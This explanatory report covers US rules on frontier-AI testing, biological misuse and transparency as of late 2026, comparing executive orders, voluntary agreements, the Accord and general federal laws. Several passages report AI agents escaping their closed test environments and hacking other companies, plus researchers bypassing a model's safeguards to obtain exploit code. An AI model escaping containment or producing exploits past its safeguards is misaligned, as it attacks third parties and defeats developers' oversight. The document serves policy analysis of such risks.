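# US law on AI safety testing, biological misuse and developer transparency: what is missing federally, what the states require, and how other countries compare

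## What would testing, biological misuse and transparency rules require of an AI developer?

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to test them for dangerous capabilities, restrict their use for making biological weapons, or disclose risks and accidents. A few states have passed laws on parts of this, and a federal office tests some models by agreement with the companies. The AI laws Congress has passed mostly address other matters. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Congressional Research Service survey for members of Congress, counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that mention AI. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defence bills, and none gave an agency broad power over how companies develop or use AI.

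A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, rather than a user such as a hospital that summarises patient notes with it. The rules discussed here apply to developers because only they can examine a model before anyone else has it.

American legal texts often use the term "dual-use foundation model" for what the law firm Paul, Weiss notes is commonly called frontier AI. The term comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covers models that learn from broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's three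 examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model with such capabilities still fits the definition even if it refuses dangerous requests.

### The three kinds of duty

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that fail before it is released. For example, a developer might put a new model in a closed network with flawed software and have specialists try to get it to find the flaws and write working attacks. This adversarial testing is called red-teaming. If the model succeeds more often than a limit set in advance, the developer delays the release until the safeguards stop the attacks. Developers already do a good deal of this testing, but they decide how to do it. A law would have to settle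 which dangers they test for, who does the testing, and what must happen after a bad result. If the law required nothing after a bad result, the developer could still choose to release the model.

Restrictions on biological misuse limit what a model will do for its users. A rule might require a developer's chatbot to refuse step-by-step help with making a virus more contagious, except for researchers whose identity and institution the developer has checked. Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, because vaccine research uses many of the same techniques. Refusals also offer little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), since anyone can then retrain the model to comply.

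Transparency rules require a developer to disclose standing information, usually a safety framework, and to report safety incidents. A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The journalist Sanger (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the closed environments meant to hold them and hacked into other companies, and that the developers almost always found out afterward. An incident rule would specify whom a developer must inform in such a case, within how many days, and with what details.

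A rule can cover all three subjects but impose only one of the duties. Order 14110, for example, imposed a transparency duty by requiring companies to report the results of their tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. It did not limit the information a model could provide to users.

### Which instruments bind a developer

A rule such as "test every model for biological risk before release" binds a developer much more in a statute than on a company's website. The table lists the instruments from most to least binding.

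| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, companies included | The agency or attorney general it names, through the courts; sometimes injured people who sue | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Agency regulation | Companies within the power that a statute gives the agency | The agency, with the penalties the statute allows | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; a court |
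| Executive order | Federal officials and agencies | The President, as head of the executive branch | Any later President |
| Condition on federal funding | Whoever takes the money | The funding agency, which can stop payment | The funding agency; a recipient escapes it by giving up the money |
| Signed voluntary agreement | The signatories, as far as the text commits them | Usually nobody, unless the text is a contract | Any signatory that walks away |
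| Company policy | The company's own staff | Its managers and board | The company |

Executive orders generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", as a House committee wrote in 1957 in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Order 14110 gave AI companies no direct commands but told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them. The Secretary could do so only because the Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from industry. An order that invokes no such power does not bind companies. The one that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 invites developers to submit models for review and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes, formally imposes no obligations on them. The research service's introductory paper, also titled *Executive Orders*, notes that a later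 President can generally revoke any order he disagrees with.

A funding condition can constrain a university laboratory that depends on federal grants more than an executive order can. But it has no effect on a company that pays for its own research, as the large AI developers mostly do.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, compared a proposed reporting rule with the pledges companies had already made. The pledges let companies decide what to share and when. Under the rule, the Commerce Department would have chosen the questions, and a company that did not answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties.

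Signed agreements can still give the government real access. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, examine major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements gave the public no view of the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, belongs in the same row of the table as these agreements. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

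### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, but some duties are supposed to begin before training, when there is no model to measure. Developers do know in advance roughly how much computation they will buy, so many laws apply only to models whose training computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

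The usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another four.

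Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is 20% above the threshold of 10^26, the main figure in Order 14110 and one that California later adopted. With 30 trillion training tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the model would fall below the threshold, though it might be nearly as capable. The estimate also has to account for designs that use only part of the model for each token. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters are active at a time, the original total drops to about 1.2 × 10^25.

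Order 14110 also set a threshold for hardware, which was a cluster of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Several weeks is more realistic, because real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed.

A single compute threshold most clearly misses small specialised models. A model that learns from gene or protein sequences may matter a great deal for biological risk yet take very little compute to train. Training one with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the total in the worked case above. Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models that learn primarily from biological sequence data.

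Later training is harder to deal with. Developers and anyone else with a finished model's weights can train it further to improve it at a particular task. In the reporting rule that Bullock described, the Commerce Department tried to cover this by including such fine-tuning in its definition of training (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). However, the duty to report arose from a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and the text did not specify whether several smaller runs on the same model added up. A small model can also learn from a large one's answers, and a model can do better on hard problems by computing for longer when someone uses it. A count of training operations barely reflects either kind of improvement.

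Thresholds also become outdated. When the department published its proposal in September 2024, it judged that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, and it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. Order 14110 had required the department to keep the figures up to date. The June 2026 order avoids this problem by using a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations, but a developer cannot work out from public figures whether its model is covered.

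### From the pledges of 2023 to the present

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made voluntary safety commitments, including internal and external testing before release. Sanger writes that the central idea was for the companies to monitor themselves, because federal rules could not keep pace with new models. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, told him that its drafters knew then that promises alone would not be enough, and that an executive order followed for this reason. Buchanan was speaking three years later, and he has since consulted for Anthropic, but the timing fits his account, as Executive Order 14110 was issued in October 2023.

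The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and the protection of that training against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

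Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Until NIST produced guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report results of tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication only if they had run such tests.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed that September would have required companies to email the bureau each quarter about any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that this would take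 all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which is the full-time work of two or three people.

The main objection came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, which argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute and gives no authority to require peacetime reports from AI companies. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one, since Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act well outside arms production. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on how the government could use the information. Bullock concluded in October 2024 that the requirements were likely to last unless the next administration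 scrapped them.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Commerce Department never finalised its proposed reporting rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

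The revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 ended federal duties to report training plans, the security and ownership of model weights, red-team results and large computing clusters. In practice, these duties had amounted to one survey, and the quarterly reports never began. The order had not required developers to test models before release, nor had it limited the biological help a model could give its users. Its revocation did not change the Defense Production Act.

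The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's Order 14110 to write standards and test models before release. Under President Trump, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works by agreement with developers. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have given it models to test.

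## Does any federal rule require a model to be tested before release?

As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, or to let a federal official examine it first. Developers can volunteer for a government review under the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and can sign an agreement that lets CAISI test their models. Six companies have also promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to set up their own checks. Companies do not need federal approval to release a model, whether or not they take part in any of these.

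### How the June order came about

The administration turned towards testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications by itself. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch holes in their software, and planned to add another 70. The White House said it opposed the expansion, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit access to the model, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 newsletter article.

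By then, officials were also considering a requirement. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan that would have made the Pentagon test the safety of AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Developers could still have sold untested models to everyone else. A day later, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

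The AI executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 does not require Pentagon testing. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical to the postponed draft.

### From the classified benchmark to government access

Much of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. In section 2, for example, the President told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 covers the review of new models. The President gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name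 for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult officials including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST.

The departments' first task was to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score models, and these tasks would measure skills such as breaking into computer networks. The departments also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets only the threshold or also rules on each model. Officials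 may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

Under the voluntary framework that the departments had to design, a company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If the government says yes, the company can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks and theft. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

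The 30 days come before the planned release to the trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to a few banks and power companies on October 1. It could give the government access at the start of September, let the partners spend October finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems, and release the model to everyone in November. It could also give the government only ten days, or no access at all. The order does not specify which tests officials run during their access, and it gives them no power to delay a release if the results are alarming. They could warn the operators of vulnerable systems and try to persuade the developer to wait.

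The scheme therefore serves more to give defenders a head start than to determine whether a model is safe to release. It also lets officials help decide which firms get a powerful product before their competitors. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing those firms.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. An agency therefore cannot rely on section 3 to make a company obtain a licence or wait for clearance. The clause does not ban such requirements, however. Congress could still pass one, and section 5 leaves intact any powers agencies already have under other laws.

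### Whether anyone tests for biological capability

The order's threshold depends only on cyber capability, and its text does not mention biology or chemical weapons. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. If a model passed the threshold and its developer agreed, officials would have access to it for up to 30 days. They might also use that time to test it on biological questions, but the order does not tell them to.

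The administration may have gone further when it wrote the framework. Press reports describe covered models as ones that present "national security risks", a phrase broad enough to include biological weapons. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites a person familiar with a briefing on the framework who said officials had not clearly defined the phrase. So the public record does not establish that the review includes any biological test.

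CAISI has done such testing. In November 2024, under its earlier name, it published the results of a joint test with its British counterpart of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biological and cyber tasks. Anthropic had agreed to it, and no rule would have required the company to act on a bad result.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1, and on August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House has also withheld the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4 officials discussed the finished version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, and three people familiar with the discussions said the White House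 did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on October 13 outsiders still could not determine, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears to have remained unpublished into early December.

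Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people. According to Nolan, it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they present a national security risk and are "state-of-the-art", a term officials have not clearly defined. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review them. It is also unclear who has joined. Nolan writes that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

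Under one reported term, developers would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log in detail who used it, and limit their own employees' access. This would go further than anything in the order's text. Companies normally use a new model internally well before customers see it, and internal use can itself be dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the hacks by escaped agents in the summer of 2026. Limiting staff access would be a rare check on internal use, but it would bind only companies that volunteer, and only during the review.

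The framework appears to exclude models with published weights, including the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which according to Nolan are among those that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could hardly have reached them anyway. American developers of open models may avoid a review that could slow them down, but they may also lose customers to closed models that the government has reviewed. These developers could not easily argue their side, because officials largely left them out of the early briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published.

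Critics object to the secrecy for nearly opposite reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and said it was more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

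Thierer's charge depends on whether a company can decline a review without being penalized in some other way. The order's text doesn't support the charge, since it explicitly rules out licensing. The Mythos episode lends it some support, because the White House objected to wider access to a model even though no rule required White House approval. A published framework would at least show what officials expect of companies and whether refusal has consequences, which smaller developers now have to guess.

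### CAISI and its agreements

The June order does not mention CAISI, and Congress has not established the unit in statute. The Commerce Department can therefore reorganise it at will, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. The House Science Committee voted in June 2026 to put CAISI into statute, but both chambers would still have to pass the bill. A permanent legal basis for CAISI would not require developers to submit models unless the bill also imposed that duty.

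CAISI's agreements cover most of the leading American developers and give it access to models regardless of their cyber scores, which the June order does not guarantee. But a developer that dislikes how a test is going can stop cooperating, and CAISI cannot fine it or withhold a licence.

CAISI's tests have also become less visible. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Gizmodo article describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. The order's text fits that account, because it puts the NSA in charge of deciding what counts as a covered model and lists NIST among those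 to be consulted.

Publishing test results matters especially in a voluntary scheme, because CAISI cannot require a developer to fix a problem. If a poor result is public, customers, investors and journalists can press the developer to act. Otherwise only the developer and a few officials know of the result, and the developer can release the model without facing that pressure.

### What six companies promised in the Accord

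President Trump signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes at length. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend) in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. An independent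 outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor and oversee the fixes.

This list does include biology, but the commitment is to monitor models "during training and deployment", and each company decides what monitoring involves. No model has to pass a test before release, and no level of danger requires a company to hold one back. The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a company's only biological control is a filter that blocks a short list of virus names. If an auditor found that the filter blocked every name on the list, the company would have kept its promise, even if the model answered the same questions when users described the viruses without naming them.

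The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings carry antitrust risk because the companies are competitors setting terms together. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but they did not call for a law now.

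### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On October 4 the President announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They adopted a charter on October 15 that gave them 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

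At that meeting they agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders had already told AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

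Members of the Force met the signatories on December 3. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended for xAI. The White House then announced dates for parts of the Accord (CNA, 2026). The table compares them with the four layers.

| Layer of the Accord | What the companies are to do | Date | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
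| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them | January 31, 2027 | "committed" |
| Internal team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
| Board committee | Meet to review the company's compliance with the Accord | January 31, 2027 | "will aim to" |

The dates make the Accord easier to check. By the start of January, each company should be able to name its auditor, and any that cannot will have missed a date the White House announced publicly. The dates are less useful for judging how good the checks will be. A company could hire an auditor on December 30 and give it very little to examine, and each company's own board committee is to judge whether the company has complied. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December 2026.

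### If a signatory does nothing

If one of the six companies reaches February 2027 without an auditor or a meeting of its board committee, it faces no fine under the Accord, and no official can use the Accord to suspend its models or stop its next release. The Force's working group could ask for an explanation, and the President could criticise the company in public. That pressure may be considerable for a firm that sells to the government or needs its goodwill, but its strength depends on who holds office and what else they want from the company.

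Outsiders might never learn that the company had ignored an auditor's report, because the reports go to the board committee and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. A journalist could discover fairly easily that the company had no auditor, but an ignored report would be much harder to uncover.

Voluntary commitments could still matter in court. The law firm commentary *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) argues that they can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Someone harmed by a model might argue that its developer was negligent because it skipped an audit that its main competitors had accepted as necessary. The claimant would then have to persuade a court that the audit would have prevented the harm. Such a lawsuit could make a developer pay damages after a released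 model caused harm, but it would not require the developer to test its next model before release.

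## What can federal agencies do to AI developers under general laws?

Federal agencies can investigate, sue and sometimes stop an AI developer under laws that Congress wrote for businesses in general. As of early December 2026, none of these laws requires developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities. The table lists the main powers, along with civil liability, which injured people enforce themselves.

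| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | A deceptive claim, or a practice likely to cause consumers substantial injury | Documents, testimony and changes in conduct | The agency has to build a case against each company |
| Computer-crime law | Deliberate access to a computer without permission | Fines, prison terms and damages | Accidents that nobody intended |
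| Securities law | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Disclosure, penalties and damages | Dangers to the public that barely affect investors |
| Civil liability | Injury from carelessness or a defective product | Damages | The victim has to prove what caused the harm |
| Procurement | A company's bid for government business | Contract terms, including tests | The company can turn down the contract |
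| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Reports, records and priority for government orders | Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| Export controls | A transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner | A licence, which officials can refuse | Use by Americans, and perhaps remote use by anyone |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency with a foreign source | A halt to dealings that involve foreign interests | "Informational materials", which Congress exempted |

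### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the probe that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that investigators are looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. As of October 1, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,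 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a misleading claim or omission. If a developer advertised that its agents could not leave their test environment when it knew that some had, the FTC could sue without any AI statute. A developer that promised nothing about its agents would be harder to sue, because the FTC would probably have to show that its conduct was unfair. Unfair conduct causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the conduct's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can in principle act before anyone is harmed. But the known victims of the escaped agents include organisations such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the FTC would have to connect those intrusions to an injury to consumers.

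An FTC settlement with an AI developer might resemble the agency's data-security settlements, in which companies have often accepted 20-year orders that require an outside assessment every two years. A similar order could make the developer test its models regularly, but it would bind only that developer, and its terms would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a complete overhaul of the company's data security without explaining what that involved. The FTC can usually seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, so a first offence under the general ban often brings no fine.

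### Hackers, investors and injured people

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, clearly covers a person who uses a model to break into a bank. It applies less clearly when an agent breaks out of a test by itself, as happened in the summer of 2026. Prosecutors have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access and wasn't merely careless, and the developer's staff may have intended only to run the test. A company would find it harder to argue this if it kept running an agent after learning that the agent attacked outside systems.

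Securities law covers statements to investors, including those by private companies that sell shares. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially to go public, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A company that goes public must describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. If the company lied about its safety tests, the Securities and Exchange Commission or its investors could sue.

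Listed companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so if a developer's agent broke into another company, the victim might have to report it but the developer might not.

Injured people can sue under state law for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose an intruder gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that reasonable testing would have caught the weakness, and that the attack would not have succeeded without the model. The developer could answer that a criminal caused the harm, or that the intruder could have obtained the same code elsewhere. A case against a developer whose own agent attacked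 the hospital would be simpler, since the developer could not blame a criminal. Even then, many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the lost business that hacking often causes.

Under product liability law, victims who can prove a defect may not have to prove carelessness, but courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a boy who had killed himself pursue product claims over the design of Character.AI, a consumer chatbot app. That early ruling did not decide whether a general-purpose model is defective because a user can misuse it.

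### Government contracts and the Defense Production Act

An agency that buys AI can require testing in the contract. This gives it influence over developers that want federal business, but it can also use that influence to push for fewer safeguards. The Pentagon demanded the use of Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive, finding that the measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic. The company was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June.

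The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from AI developers. The Biden administration used it to survey AI companies under Executive Order 14110, and a new administration could use it again to ask for test results. The Act also lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work. Neither power clearly lets the government make a company run a test it has chosen not to run.

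### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Export controls gave the government a faster way to stop a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either one. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

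Lutnick's order legally required a licence for foreign access to the model. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The headline of *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the model as "banned" by the government. That was not the order's legal effect, but the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, had good reason to call it "tantamount to a blanket ban" in practice.

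It is less clear whether officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. An administration official told Axios that they had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's June 30 account does not mention such a request. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the government's concern. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had sought a voluntary pause.

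The concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and had it write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that, in its own tests, every other model could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI as the unit that makes such assessments.

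Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. BIS can do this through a private "is informed" letter, without public comment.

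The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users see the model's answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Another doubt is that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

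The government could argue that access to a model might amount to a transfer of technology, because foreign developers can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on its replies, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework plausible, suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. However, Lutnick's letter restricted both models entirely rather than particular answers.

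According to the Harvard Law Review essay, emergency economic powers would have been an even weaker basis. The Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The existing emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports.

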